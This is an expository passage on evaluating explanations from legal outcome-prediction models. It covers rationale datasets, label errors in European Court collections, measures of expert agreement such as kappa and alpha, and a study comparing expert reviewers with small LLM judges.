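A judgment of the European Court often cites numbered paragraphs of its own facts, for example "see paragraphs 2 and 4". Chalkidis and colleagues used a text-matching program to collect these references for about 11,000 cases, which cost almost nothing compared with expert marking. They call these references "silver" rationales and the expert's markings "gold" rationales.

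The silver rationales usually contain fewer paragraphs than the expert marked, and they include some he left out, such as a statement that a national court rejected the applicant's allegations, which the judgment mentions for technical reasons. Still, both standards ranked the researchers' models in the same order. This suggests that court references can help a developer choose between versions of a tool, even if they are too patchy for judging a single highlight. But the evidence is thin, because most differences between the models were smaller than the variation between training runs of the same model.

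### Comparing a model's precedents with a judge's

Judges also justify decisions by citing earlier cases. *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models* (2024) used those citations as a standard. Valvoda and Cotterell extracted the cases each European Court judgment cites and checked whether the same cases had influenced a model's prediction.

A classifier doesn't cite anything, but it learned from past cases, and some of them affect a given prediction more than others. The obvious way to measure the effect of one training case is to remove it, retrain the model and see how the result for the new case changes. With more than 8,000 training cases, that would mean more than 8,000 rounds of training. The researchers instead used influence functions, which estimate the effect from a single trained model:

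Influence of z on z′ = −g(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here z is a training case and z′ is the new case. g(z) is the gradient of the model's error on z, which describes how learning from z would change the model's internal numbers, and g(z′) is the same quantity for the new case. H is a matrix that describes how strongly the training data as a whole counteract such changes. The result estimates how the error on the new case would change if the training case counted slightly more in training.

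Valvoda and Cotterell then sorted the earlier cases by their relation to the new one. A precedent is "applied" if the judge cites it and reaches the same outcome, and "distinguished" if the judge cites it but reaches a different outcome. They also made a much broader comparison that included every past case with the same claimed articles, whether or not the judge cited it.

The highest reported correlation between the model's influential cases and the judges' precedents was 0.18, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. This figure comes from the broad comparison, which covers past cases with the same claims and the same finding of a violation. For precedents that judges cited, the highest correlation was 0.013, and for cited precedents that they distinguished, it was practically zero.

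The figures 0.013 and 0.18 are not directly comparable, because cited precedents are rare. If a property holds for a share p of all pairs of cases, its rank correlation with a continuous score cannot exceed roughly √(3p(1 − p)). The researchers counted 2,012 citations of applied precedents with a violation, against 643,377 pairs in the matching broad group, so p is at most about 0.003. Even a model that ranked every cited case first would therefore reach a correlation of only about 0.1. The result of 0.013 is still far below that maximum, but comparing it with 0.18 makes it look worse than it is.

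More accurate models did not have a better match. The most accurate model had an F1 score of 0.68 and an overall correlation of 0.085, while the least accurate had an F1 score of 0.64 and an overall correlation of 0.137. A developer therefore can't use accuracy in place of this comparison.

The comparison describes how a model differs from judges in general, but it is a poor basis for rejecting a particular explanation. A judgment cites only some of the cases that would support it, and the influence scores are estimates. Extracting the citations takes little effort, but the method requires access to the model's training data and internal numbers, which a court that buys a commercial tool may not have.

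### Artificial problems with known rules

Researchers can avoid the missing answer key by inventing the law. In 1993 Trevor Bench-Capon, a researcher in AI and law, made up a welfare benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. An applicant qualifies only if all six conditions hold:

1. The applicant has reached pension age, which is 60 for women and 65 for men.
2. The applicant has paid contributions in four of the last five years.
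3. The applicant is married to the patient.
4. The applicant is not absent from the United Kingdom.
5. The applicant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
6. The hospital is within a set distance if the spouse is an in-patient, or beyond it if the spouse is an out-patient.

A computer can generate thousands of applicants, with irrelevant details about each, and the correct reason for every refusal follows from the rules. Bench-Capon's neural networks decided about 99 per cent of test cases correctly, yet they had not learned all six conditions in the rules.

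For example, suppose half of all applicants qualify, and the others fail the six conditions in each of the 63 possible combinations equally often. A model that ignores the age rule but applies the other five correctly is wrong only about applicants who fail the age rule alone, which is one of the 63 combinations. Those applicants make up 1.6 per cent of the unqualified applicants and 0.8 per cent of all applicants, so the model's accuracy is 99.2 per cent.

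In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (2021), Cor Steging, Silja Renooij and Bart Verheij used this problem to develop a method for testing what a model has learned. They generated test cases that vary one condition while the applicant meets all the others. For the age rule, a sound model should switch from refusal to approval at 60 for women and 65 for men. Networks that did very well on ordinary test cases did much worse on these, which revealed the conditions they had failed to learn. The networks learned the rules better after they were retrained on refused applicants who each failed just one condition. The researchers applied the same approach to cases generated from the rules of Dutch tort law.

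*Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, a companion study from the same year, examined such networks with LIME and a related method called SHAP. Both methods could identify relevant features even when the network had not learned the right rule. For example, if a network approves everyone over 62, an explanation that lists "age" is faithful and looks sensible to a lawyer, but the network wrongly refuses women of 61 and wrongly approves men of 63.

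Failure on an artificial problem is strong evidence against a training method, because the failure can't be blamed on an ambiguous standard. Success is harder to interpret, because the invented benefit uses structured fields such as age and capital, while a real case file is prose, and no program can generate a correct answer to whether a court's reasons for detention were "relevant and sufficient". Producing the cases is easy, and most of the work is in writing rules that resemble the real law closely enough for the result to matter.

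### When the recorded outcome is wrong

Some datasets wrongly record procedural rejections as "no violation", and the error can be widespread. Namazov and colleagues checked two widely used collections of European Court cases, published in 2019 and 2021, and counted how many cases labelled "no violation" were real findings of no violation.

| Collection and portion | Labelled "no violation" | Real findings of no violation |
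|---|---|---|
| 2019, training | 3,549 | 652 |
| 2019, development | 690 | 109 |
| 2019, test | 1,024 | 382 |
| 2021, training | 762 | 726 |
| 2021, development | 148 | 147 |
| 2021, test | 135 | 132 |

In the 2019 training set, 82 per cent of these labels were wrong. Most of the errors came from 2,612 inadmissible cases, which the Court had rejected without deciding whether there was a violation. In other cases the Court did find a violation, but its conclusion did not contain the keywords the dataset's creators had searched for.

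Such errors also affect what a model learns and what its explanations contain. T.Y.S.S and colleagues, who had noticed the inadmissible cases in 2022, found that almost all of them opened with the same standard sentence about the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer. These cases also had lower paragraph numbers than the others. A classifier trained on these texts had an F1 score of 0.81, which fell to 0.51 when the researchers removed the paragraph numbers from the test texts. The model had partly learned to recognise a document format, so a faithful explanation would have highlighted the numbers.

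Labels can also be too coarse. *Pre-trained Language Models for the Legal Domain* (2022) notes that an Indian appeal may contain several claims, each of which the judge accepts or rejects. In the larger version of their dataset, Malik and colleagues label the whole document "accepted" if the court accepted even one claim. If the court dismissed the main claim but accepted another, a correct explanation of the dismissal would contradict the label.

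### Combining the standards

A tester should check the labels first, because every later comparison depends on them. The tester can draw 50 cases at random from each outcome class and read the court's conclusion in each case. With an error rate like that of the 2019 training set, about 40 of the 50 "no violation" labels would be wrong, and the problem would be obvious within an hour or two. With the 2021 training set, the sample would contain only two or three errors, so finding none in a sample doesn't prove that all the labels are correct.

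If the developer can retrain the model, retraining it on an artificial problem is a next step that takes little effort. The problem should contain the kind of rule that matters in the tool's field, such as a time limit with exceptions. For real cases, the court's own references can cover the whole collection and help to compare versions of the tool. Experts can mark a smaller sample to check whether those references are a fair substitute for expert marks.

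Experts should also record alternative sets of relevant paragraphs, each of which would be enough on its own. In the detention file, one set might be paragraphs 7 and 8 (the identical orders) and another might be paragraphs 12 and 13 (the prosecutor's inactivity). If the tool ranks paragraphs 12 and 13 highest, it scores 0 against the first set and 1 against the second, and the tester keeps the higher score. Allowing alternatives also makes lucky matches more likely, so the tester has to score the random baseline against every set and keep its highest score too.

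It is just as useful to compare a tool's score with how closely experts agree with each other. T.Y.S.S and colleagues suggest this agreement as a natural upper limit for the score, and in 2022 they knew of no study that had measured it for these cases. A score of 0.54 is far below that limit if two lawyers score 0.9 against each other, but close to it if they score 0.6.

The standards will sometimes conflict. If a tool highlights the passages that experts marked but fails on an artificial version of the same rule, it may be finding the right facts but applying the wrong test. The tester can check this by changing a fact in a real file, such as the length of detention, and seeing how the prediction responds. If the tool highlights a passage that no expert marked, a lawyer should read it before anyone counts it as an error, since it may contain a good reason that the experts left out.

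## Choosing criteria and experts and measuring their agreement

If someone asks two lawyers whether an explanation is "good", one may check the law while the other considers whether a client could follow the text. Their verdicts can differ even if they agree on every point of law. Experts therefore need narrower questions. A few small studies of what lawyers and other professionals want from explanations help in choosing those questions.

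### What lawyers ask of explanations

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) invented a bank whose software refuses loans and gives the customer an explanation. Experts on the GDPR played the bank's in-house legal consultant and judged whether the explanations met the regulation's requirements for automated decisions. The researchers trained a real model on German loan records from the 1970s and used it to produce four kinds of explanation:

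- A global SHAP chart showed how much each feature, such as savings or the loan amount, influenced the model's decisions on average.
- A local SHAP chart showed how each feature moved one applicant's score. In one example, the features together raised the score for "bad credit" from an average of 0.30 to 0.68.
- A DICE table showed altered versions of the applicant whom the model would accept. The real applicant had no current account and no guarantor, while one of the altered versions had a guarantor and an overdrawn account.
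- A LORE rule gave conditions for the decision. One rule required a "checking_account" value above 0.50, which is a number on the model's internal scale and not an amount in euros.

The researchers contacted about thirty experts, received nine valid questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews. Every participant saw the global chart and two of the other explanations, chosen at random, for one customer the bank had rightly refused and one it had wrongly refused.

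Most participants found the explanations incomplete and hard to understand. They objected that the global chart contained nothing about the individual customer. The DICE table did better, as a small majority thought a customer could use it to contest the decision, though not to check whether the decision was lawful and fair. When the four people who saw a LORE rule were asked how well they understood the decision, their answers ranged from "not at all" to "very well". In the interviews, participants generally wanted text alongside the charts, and one complained that most explanations lacked the arguments a customer would want to make. State and colleagues conclude that the experts' view of legal compliance depended closely on whether customers could use an explanation to exercise their rights. The EU Court of Justice took a similar approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

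The study is useful for finding out what lawyers care about, but not for ranking the methods. Only four to eight people rated each local explanation, and most of the experts were academics whom the researchers reached through their own professional network. The researchers also told participants in the questionnaire to assume that the explanations were true to the model, so nobody judged faithfulness.

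In *Explainable artificial intelligence, lawyer's perspective*, Górski and Ramakrishna (2021) had legal professionals judge the accuracy of explanations of a model that classifies legal texts. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, a method first developed for images that uses a network's gradients to find the parts of the input that contributed most to a prediction. The lawyers also described the qualities they wanted in a legal decision system. The researchers treated the study as a pilot for a larger one.

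Asking lawyers to rate the "accuracy" of a highlight is risky. A lawyer who reads a highlight can judge only its plausibility, but readers of the results may think the rating measures faithfulness.

Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025) interviewed eight people about the EU AI Act for *From Regulation to Interaction*. The interviewees said that explainability has no agreed definition and that a suitable explanation depends on who will read it. Several feared that companies would meet vague legal requirements with superficial explanations, which is a good reason not to credit a tool merely for offering an explanation. But the study lists only one of the eight as a legal expert. The others included a data engineer and an account executive, so the results reflect the views of the AI industry more than those of lawyers.

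### Turning expectations into questions

What lawyers want from an explanation includes several properties that can come apart, so an evaluator should ask about each one separately. For the detention case, the questions might look like this:

| Question | Possible answers | Who can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the file contain the stated facts? | Yes, no | Any lawyer who reads the file |
| Would the stated reasons justify a violation of Article 5(3)? | Sound, incomplete, unsound | A specialist in Convention law |
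| Is the highlighted text alone enough to conclude a violation? | Yes, no | A specialist in Convention law |
| Would the explanation help someone contest the result? | A graded scale | A lawyer who litigates such cases |
| Can an applicant understand the explanation? | A short comprehension test | Applicants |

The second question concerns legal soundness and the third concerns expert sufficiency. Ratings of clarity or usefulness, like those that three practising advocates gave *Vichara*, can't replace either question, because an explanation can be clear and seem useful but cite a repealed statute.

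The last row of the table calls for applicants because lawyers can only guess what lay people understand. State and colleagues asked their experts whether each explanation was clear to an "average individual", and one interviewee doubted that such a person exists. Another item asked whether the customer could verify the "lawfulness and fairness" of the decision, which left no suitable answer for a lawyer who thought the explanation helped with lawfulness but not with fairness. The researchers acknowledge that leading questions may also have biased their results.

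### Yes-or-no answers and graded scales

A yes-or-no question suits a decision someone has to make, such as whether a judge may rely on the explanation. It also produces a failure rate that is easy to interpret. However, it doesn't separate minor errors from serious ones, because a small omission and an invented precedent both count as "no".

A graded scale can separate the two, but lawyers use scales differently. Two equally satisfied lawyers may rate the same explanation 3 and 4. The middle of the scale is especially hard to interpret. Many participants in the credit study neither agreed nor disagreed with the statements about local SHAP charts. They may have been undecided or may not have understood the chart. A separate "cannot tell" option would have distinguished these cases.

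A short scale with a description of each level is probably the best compromise for rating legal soundness. "Sound" could mean that the explanation has no error or gap that affects the conclusion, "incomplete" that it leaves out a necessary step which a lawyer could supply from the file, and "unsound" that a step is wrong. The expert should give a reason for any verdict below "sound" so that someone else can check it.

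### What the expert should see

To judge expert sufficiency, an expert has to read the highlighted text before the rest of the file, because they can't forget the other facts once they have read them. To judge whether an explanation omits something important, the expert needs the whole file, preferably without highlights at first. *Effects of XAI on Legal Process* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2023) reports that highlighting may change how people distribute their attention during a legal task. An expert who starts with the highlighted version may therefore overlook an important paragraph that the tool left unmarked.

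Knowing the court's decision can also influence an expert's verdict. Once experts know that the Court found a violation, the facts that point to one stand out. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023) withheld the outcome in *From Dissonance to Insights*, a study of disagreement between legal experts, because they worried that experts who disagreed with the outcome would explain it in a biased way. Their experts read the facts of a human rights case and the articles the applicant relied on, then predicted the result and marked the text that supported their own prediction.

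Experts who review a tool's reasons usually have to see its prediction, because the reasons are meant to support it. But the evaluator can still withhold the court's decision and ask the experts for their own prediction before showing them the tool's.

If possible, the expert should not know whether a person or a model produced the explanation. The evaluator can put explanations from both into the same format and show them in random order. This is harder when the formats differ, as a SHAP chart and a LORE rule do. Evaluators should also keep their own opinions out of the instructions. In *The Explanation Dialogues*, the 2023 design paper for the credit study, the researchers set out their reading of the GDPR and said they would not share it with participants.

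### Who counts as an expert

Years of experience are easy to check but are a poor guide to whether someone can answer a particular question. Dhaini and colleagues accepted anyone with at least four years in law, policy or AI development, so their study of a legal act ended up with one legal expert. Xu and colleagues' two experts had more relevant backgrounds. One had been a case lawyer at the European Court of Human Rights, and the other was a visiting law professor who studies how the Convention system supervises states and had spent three months at the Court as a trainee. A tax lawyer with thirty years in practice would have been less suitable for that task but a better choice for checking explanations of interest on late tax.

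Evaluators should also report how many people they approached. Of about thirty experts invited to the credit study, nine completed the questionnaire. Dhaini and colleagues contacted 50 people to find eight participants. People who agree to take part may be more interested in explainable AI than their colleagues, or more critical of it.

Even well-qualified experts need some practice with the criteria before they rate the real sample. Xu and colleagues set aside ten of their 50 cases for practice and used them to refine the written guidelines.

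### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two lawyers each accept or reject the same 50 explanations without consulting each other. The numbers are invented.

| | Lawyer B accepts | Lawyer B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer A accepts | 40 | 4 |
| Lawyer A rejects | 4 | 2 |

The two lawyers agree on 42 of the 50 explanations, or 84 per cent. But each accepts 44 of the 50, and two people who accept that often would agree most of the time even if they decided at random. The probability that both accept by chance is 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.7744, and the probability that both reject is 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.0144, so the expected chance agreement is 0.7888.

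Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the two raters achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.84 − 0.7888) / (1 − 0.7888) = 0.0512 / 0.2112 ≈ 0.24

Chance alone would produce agreement on about 39.4 explanations. The lawyers agreed on 2.6 more than that, out of a possible 10.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would produce.

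The raw agreement of 84 per cent is high because both lawyers accepted most of the explanations. Each lawyer rejected six, but they agreed on only two of those rejections. If the review is meant to catch bad explanations, this is a serious weakness that the raw figure does not show.

Kappa depends heavily on how common each verdict is. If both lawyers had accepted 21 explanations, both had rejected 21, and they had split on the other eight as before, raw agreement would still be 84 per cent, but chance agreement would be only 50 per cent and kappa would be 0.68. When lawyers reject only a handful of explanations, the sample contains little evidence that they can recognise a bad one, and a low kappa correctly reflects this. It does not prove that they were careless, because careful lawyers can also get a low kappa when they review a tool that rarely makes mistakes. Evaluators should publish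 all four counts so that readers can see why kappa is low.

The estimate is also imprecise. For the 50 explanations in the example, the standard large-sample formula gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for kappa of about −0.13 to 0.62.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa is for two raters who both rate every item. Krippendorff's alpha also works with more raters, missing ratings and graded scales. It compares the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement that chance would produce:

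α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

In the example, observed disagreement is 8/50 = 0.16. Expected disagreement is the probability that two verdicts drawn at random from all 100 differ. With 88 acceptances and 12 rejections, this is 2 × 88 × 12 / (100 × 99) = 0.213. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.16/0.213 = 0.25, almost the same as kappa.

For graded scales, the evaluator also has to decide how much each disagreement counts. Suppose two lawyers rate four explanations from 1 to 5. One gives 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the other gives 2, 1, 5 and 4, so their ratings always differ by one point. Alpha is −0.17 if all differences count equally, regardless of size, but 0.825 if differences are squared. The squared version assumes that the steps from 1 to 2 and from 4 to 5 are equal, which may not be true of legal quality. An ordinal version of alpha relies only on the order of the ratings.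 Evaluators should choose a version before they see the ratings and report which one they used.

A high alpha or kappa doesn't prove that the verdicts are right. For example, two lawyers who both believe that a repealed statute is still in force may both accept an incorrect explanation that relies on it.

### Why legal experts disagree

Xu and colleagues measured how closely their two experts agreed on which passages of European Court cases were relevant. The experts marked 40 cases containing 76 complaints under particular articles of the Convention. The researchers compared the markings word by word and calculated kappa for each complaint. The mean was 0.24, the same as in the invented example, and the values ranged from −0.03 to 0.56. Kappa reached 0.4 for only 13 of the 76 complaints.

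Raw agreement would have been much higher. The cases averaged 2,764 words, of which one expert marked an average of 485 per complaint and the other 373. Two people marking those shares of the text at random would agree on about 74 per cent of the words, mainly because both would leave most of the text unmarked.

The researchers then looked for features of the complaints that went with higher or lower agreement.

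| Feature of the complaint | Mean kappa with the feature | Mean kappa without it |
|---|---|---|
| The Court's database omits the complaint | 0.086 | 0.278 |
| It concerns Article 6 (fair trial) | 0.150 | 0.260 |
| The judges did not vote unanimously | 0.344 | 0.218 |
| The Court lists the case as a key case | 0.249 | 0.242 |

The biggest difference concerns complaints missing from the Court's database, which tends to record only the main ones. The experts said they needed to know whether a complaint was main or secondary, but the instructions did not specify this. They had a similar problem with Article 6, which contains many separate guarantees. If one expert is thinking about the length of the proceedings and the other about the impartiality of the judges, they will mark different paragraphs. Some of the disagreement therefore probably arose because the experts were answering different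 questions, and an evaluator can reduce it by stating the exact complaint. Another possible cause is that a judgment may contain few facts about a secondary complaint, which leaves the experts with less obvious text to agree on.

Agreement was also lower in cases with more paragraphs (a correlation of −0.27). The experts complained that repetition and excessive detail made marking difficult.

The result for divided courts is surprising because lawyers would seem most likely to disagree where the judges did. Xu and colleagues suggest that the law may have settled since those cases. Judges may also disagree about the outcome while agreeing about which facts matter, in which case highlights would not show their disagreement. The experts told the researchers they might select the same facts but interpret them differently.

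The researchers also report that the experts agreed more on the text when they predicted different outcomes. But the paper's description of its coding implies that they agreed more when their predictions matched, so neither version is reliable.

These comparisons are exploratory. Because the researchers tested seven features, a stricter significance threshold is appropriate, and only the results for omitted complaints and divided courts meet it. Many complaints also came from the same case, so the 76 values are not fully independent.

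Even so, the experts agreed with each other more than with any model. Xu and colleagues used integrated gradients to extract highlights from six models. The highest mean kappa between a model and an expert was about 0.12 for one expert and 0.10 for the other, compared with 0.24 between the experts. Models that were also given the text of the relevant article predicted outcomes better, but their highlights hardly matched the experts' any better.

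Some disagreement would remain even with perfect instructions. Santosh and colleagues describe legal argument as a contest in which each side builds a theory from the law and the facts to support the result it wants. Two specialists may both understand the detention file and still disagree about whether the national courts gave "relevant and sufficient" reasons, and a judge who sees this disagreement learns that the point is arguable.

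Other disagreements are errors, such as when one lawyer missed a paragraph. The evaluator can often tell which kind a disagreement is from the lawyers' written reasons. It also helps to have each lawyer reassess a few of the same explanations several weeks later, because lawyers who contradict their own earlier verdicts are unlikely to agree with others.

### Majority vote, discussion or every verdict

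A majority vote is a poor way to find defects, though it gives developers the single verdict they often want for each explanation. Suppose each of three lawyers has a 40 per cent chance of missing a kind of legal error, independently of the others. The majority will miss it 35 per cent of the time, which is hardly better than one lawyer alone, while all three will miss it only 6 per cent of the time.

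An evaluator who looks up the law whenever at least one lawyer rejects an explanation will therefore catch many more errors, but will also have more checking to do. If each of three lawyers also wrongly rejects 10 per cent of sound explanations, about 27 per cent of the sound ones will need a check. In practice, lawyers with similar training tend to miss the same things, so a third lawyer adds less than if their mistakes were independent.

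Majority votes also hide how divided the experts were. Suppose three lawyers review ten explanations from each of two tools and unanimously reject three from each. They accept the first tool's other seven unanimously, but the second tool's other seven by two votes to one. Both tools score 7 out of 10, although the first received 21 favourable verdicts and the second only 14.

Discussion helps lawyers correct oversights, because one can point to a paragraph that another missed. But junior lawyers may defer to senior ones, and any agreement they reach together is no longer independent evidence. The lawyers should therefore record their verdicts and reasons before they talk, and the evaluator should calculate kappa or alpha from those first verdicts.

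Xu and colleagues argue for keeping the variation between experts because it carries information. This suits open legal questions, but an evaluator who keeps all the variation without discussion also keeps simple mistakes in the data.

An evaluator can combine these approaches. The lawyers first give independent verdicts, then correct any oversights in discussion. If they understood a criterion differently, the evaluator rewrites it and they rate the affected explanations again. The evaluator records any remaining disagreements with the reasons on both sides. If a developer needs one label per explanation, the evaluator can use the majority verdict, as long as the vote count appears next to it.

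### What a small sample can show

Because of the cost, many expert reviews cover only a few explanations. Suppose experts reject seven of ten. The observed failure rate is 70 per cent, but another ten explanations from the same tool could easily produce five failures or nine. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the tool's true failure rate. If p is the observed rate, n is the number of explanations, and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, the limits are:

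[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

| Failures | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 40% to 89% |
| 28 of 40 | 70% | 55% to 82% |
| 70 of 100 | 70% | 60% to 78% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 28% |

Seven failures in ten are enough to show that the tool has a serious problem, since even the lower limit means that two in five explanations fail, but not that most of its explanations fail. Ten passes in a row are limited evidence that a tool is reliable, because a tool that fails on a quarter of its explanations can still produce them. Small samples also make it hard to rank tools. A second tool with four failures in ten would have an interval of 17 to 69 per cent, which overlaps heavily with that of the first.

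The interval assumes that the evaluator drew the explanations at random from the cases in which people will use the tool, so ten detention cases provide no information about property cases. Collecting more verdicts on the same explanations doesn't narrow the interval. If five lawyers each rate the same ten explanations, they produce 50 verdicts, but the sample size is still ten.

With a budget for 100 verdicts, an evaluator could ask one lawyer to rate 100 explanations. This gives the narrowest interval but no measure of agreement. Two lawyers could instead rate the same 50. A reasonable compromise is for both lawyers to rate 20 explanations and for each to rate another 30 alone, which covers 80 explanations. The shared 20 give only a rough estimate of agreement, but they are enough to reveal a criterion that the two lawyers understand completely differently.

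## Expert review of highlighted passages

In January 2026, Namazov and colleagues tested highlights for European Court of Human Rights cases by running the model and by asking a lawyer to review them. The highlights with the best faithfulness scores mostly failed the lawyer's review. The study includes its guidelines and every verdict, so others can check how much can be learned about the model from the failures.

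### The model and the two methods

The researchers had found many wrong labels in older collections, so they built a new one with 1,573 violation cases and 1,573 cases without a violation. They trained LEGAL-BERT, a language model specialised in legal text, to tell the two apart. Its F1 score was 0.77, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. It did better on Article 8, the right to respect for private and family life (0.83), than on Article 6 (0.76).

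The researchers sent highlights from two methods, MaRC (the learned mask) and ISR, for legal review. For each case, ISR builds candidate highlights from seven ways of scoring tokens, including LIME, attention weights and random scores. It then picks the best candidate by comparing the model's output on masked and unmasked text. The researchers limited ISR to unbroken runs of at least five tokens.

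### Expert A marks, Expert B judges

Expert A read the facts of ten cases, five under each article, without the Court's conclusion. He marked the text he thought supported finding a violation of the relevant article.

Each case now had three sets of passages, one each from Expert A, MaRC and ISR, which made 30 documents. Expert B read the article and then the passages, without the rest of the file, and answered two questions about each document:

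- **Support:** Do the passages together support a violation? Expert B was to ignore whether any information was missing.
- **Expert sufficiency:** Do the passages contain more or less everything needed to conclude that the violation occurred?

Dividing the work this way helps because a lawyer who has already marked a file may reject good passages simply for differing from the ones he chose.

Four legal experts wrote Expert B's guidelines. They labelled three decisions independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the guidelines, then did the same in three more rounds of four, two and three decisions. They spent much of their effort defining when a passage "supports" a conclusion. At about an hour per decision, the twelve pilot decisions would have taken about 48 hours if all four experts read each one, not counting meetings. The overall cost of thousands of euros limited the final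 review to ten cases.

### Why the team dropped passage-by-passage ratings

The guidelines also required reviewers to judge each passage individually. Reviewers had to sort unsupportive passages into four groups: relevant but unsupportive, supportive of the opposite conclusion, irrelevant, and incomplete or contradictory. They then had to read the whole decision and judge sufficiency again. The researchers left both steps out of the final study because they found neither informative enough.

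Ratings of single passages may be hard to use, partly because of how the guidelines count passages. One unmarked word splits a highlight into two passages, each with its own verdict. If a tool highlights a sentence about the extension orders in the detention case but skips a word in three places, the sentence counts as four passages. The share of supportive passages therefore depends partly on how often a method breaks up its highlights.

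Reviewers also had to decide how much context to restore. They could look up a missing subject or what a pronoun referred to, but otherwise had to judge the text as written. Some reasons only emerge from several passages together. For example, reviewers need the whole series of extension orders to see that the courts kept repeating themselves.

### High scores, few approvals

The table shows the normalised faithfulness scores alongside Expert B's verdicts.

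| Source of the passages | Normalised sufficiency | Normalised comprehensiveness | Cases that met both expert criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 3 of 10 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 1 of 10 |
| Random scores | 0.25 | 0.45 | – |
| Expert A | – | – | 8 of 10 |

MaRC had the best scores of all the methods tested, yet Expert B rejected its passages in seven of ten cases. ISR failed in nine cases, but the contrast is weaker there because ISR was barely better than random scores on sufficiency.

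Expert B also rejected the passages chosen by Expert A, a lawyer, in two of the ten cases. A tool would have matched Expert A if Expert B had accepted its passages in eight cases.

For all 30 documents, Expert B gave the same answer to whether the highlighted passages supported a violation and whether they were enough to conclude one. The researchers treat this as consistency, but it is a little surprising because the guidelines require less for support than for a conclusion. A passage about one unexplained extension order, for example, should support a violation without being enough to conclude one. In practice the two criteria worked as a single test, so failing both is no worse than failing one.

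### What the passages looked like

Many machine-selected passages were hardly readable. ISR's selection from *Malayevy v. Russia*, a dispute over a flat, includes "the city", "family" and "000 . 8 . on 28". The last seems to be the end of a sum in roubles, a paragraph number and the start of a date. Expert B's comment on the selection begins "Random words". Other fragments in the study include "stated that, based" and "non-enforcement (section 74)".

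Some highlighted fragments stop just before the important part. In *Bul'ková v. Slovakia*, a fair-trial case about the purchase of a flat, one MaRC passage ends with "the applicant discovered". Expert A marked the full sentence, including the fact that the defendant had transferred the flat to someone else. ISR highlighted the start of the Constitutional Court's conclusion about the applicant's right to a hearing, but omitted the verb that shows whether the court found a breach.

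Expert A chose whole paragraphs or long unbroken stretches of text, and kept the order of events. His 91 passages contain 3,959 tokens, or about 44 each. MaRC produced 168 passages with 5,183 tokens, or about 31 each. Expert B saw more text from MaRC than from Expert A but found it less convincing.

In *Vassallo v. Hungary*, however, the broken text was closer to the Court's reasoning. A father had applied in February 2017 for the return of his children to Spain. According to EAPIL's *ECtHR Finds that Hungary Breached Article 8 of the European Convention* (2023), the Court held that the Hungarian procedure was incompatible with Article 8 and stressed that national procedures should allow a swift return. The passages the study prints from Expert A cover the family's history and the early orders to return the children, but stop before Hungary's Constitutional Court suspended and then cancelled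 those orders. MaRC highlighted the suspension and cancellation, but cut off the sentence at "on the grounds that".

The results list cases only by database number, but only one of the Article 8 numbers seems to match a judgment from late 2023. If that case is *Vassallo*, Expert B rejected all three selections, including Expert A's.

### The LLM judge trial

Because expert review is expensive, the researchers also tried replacing Expert B with an LLM judge. They gave the same 30 documents to Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and SaulLM-7B, a model trained on legal text. They ran each model at three temperature settings, which control how much its output varies, and took the majority answer. In a second version, the prompt included Expert B's verdicts on the other four cases under the same article.

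Agreement with Expert B was poor. These are the kappas from the first version of the prompt, with 95 per cent confidence intervals, for the best-performing model on each question:

| Question | Best model | Cohen's kappa | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert sufficiency | Llama | 0.29 | 0.00 to 0.57 |
| Support | SaulLM | 0.23 | −0.10 to 0.54 |

With the examples, Llama's kappa fell to 0.25 and SaulLM's to 0.21. Mistral's agreement on support was no better than chance in the first version and hardly better in the second (0.03). The models also rarely agreed with each other. Their highest kappa was 0.36, between Mistral and Llama.

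The individual verdicts make even the best result look weak. Llama reached 0.29 by calling 27 of the 30 documents insufficient, including nine of the twelve that Expert B judged sufficient. For five documents, SaulLM judged the passages sufficient to conclude a violation but not supportive of one, which is contradictory.

A rule that accepts all of Expert A's passages and rejects all the others would agree with Expert B on 24 of the 30 documents, for a kappa of 0.57. As printed in the study, the machine passages are all in lower case, with odd spacing and placeholders instead of apostrophes, while Expert A's have normal capitals and punctuation. A program could therefore apply the rule just by checking for capital letters, and it would beat all three models. An LLM judge could also score well on this sample just by recognising damaged text, so a high kappa would not have shown that it understood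 the law.

The three models were small and date from 2023 and 2024. The researchers chose models that anyone can download so that others could repeat the work. Their conclusion that current open-weight models are not good enough as judges goes further than the trial supports, because it did not test larger or newer models. For *Malayevy*, the study also includes answers from two other models, Mixtral and Gemma, which agreed with Expert B that ISR's passages were insufficient, but that was an easy case.

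### Bad reasons or broken text?

Namazov and colleagues conclude that the model's "reasons" for predicting a violation seem inadequate to legal experts. However, the model may have used sensible parts of the file that the extraction methods then garbled. The researchers say the main problem was that many passages were incomprehensible, and a lawyer who can't understand a passage can't tell whether the reason behind it was good.

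The verdicts also depended on the method used to select the passages. In two cases, Expert B accepted MaRC's passages but rejected ISR's. In each case, both methods explained the same prediction by the same model, so the difference can't be due to the model's reasons.

Some evidence also counts against the model. MaRC scored high on sufficiency, meaning that the model often recovered most of its original confidence from the fragments alone. A model that depended on complete legal facts should lose confidence when given only half-sentences. But MaRC optimises for much the same property that sufficiency measures, so the score doesn't show how the model processes a full file.

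The classifier predicted the Court's decision with an F1 score of 0.58 when it received only MaRC's passages, compared with 0.51 for random passages and 0.73 for passages chosen by attention weights. Attention weights also did best under ROAR. But Expert B never reviewed a set chosen by attention weights alone, so the study can't show that lawyers would reject highlights from every method.

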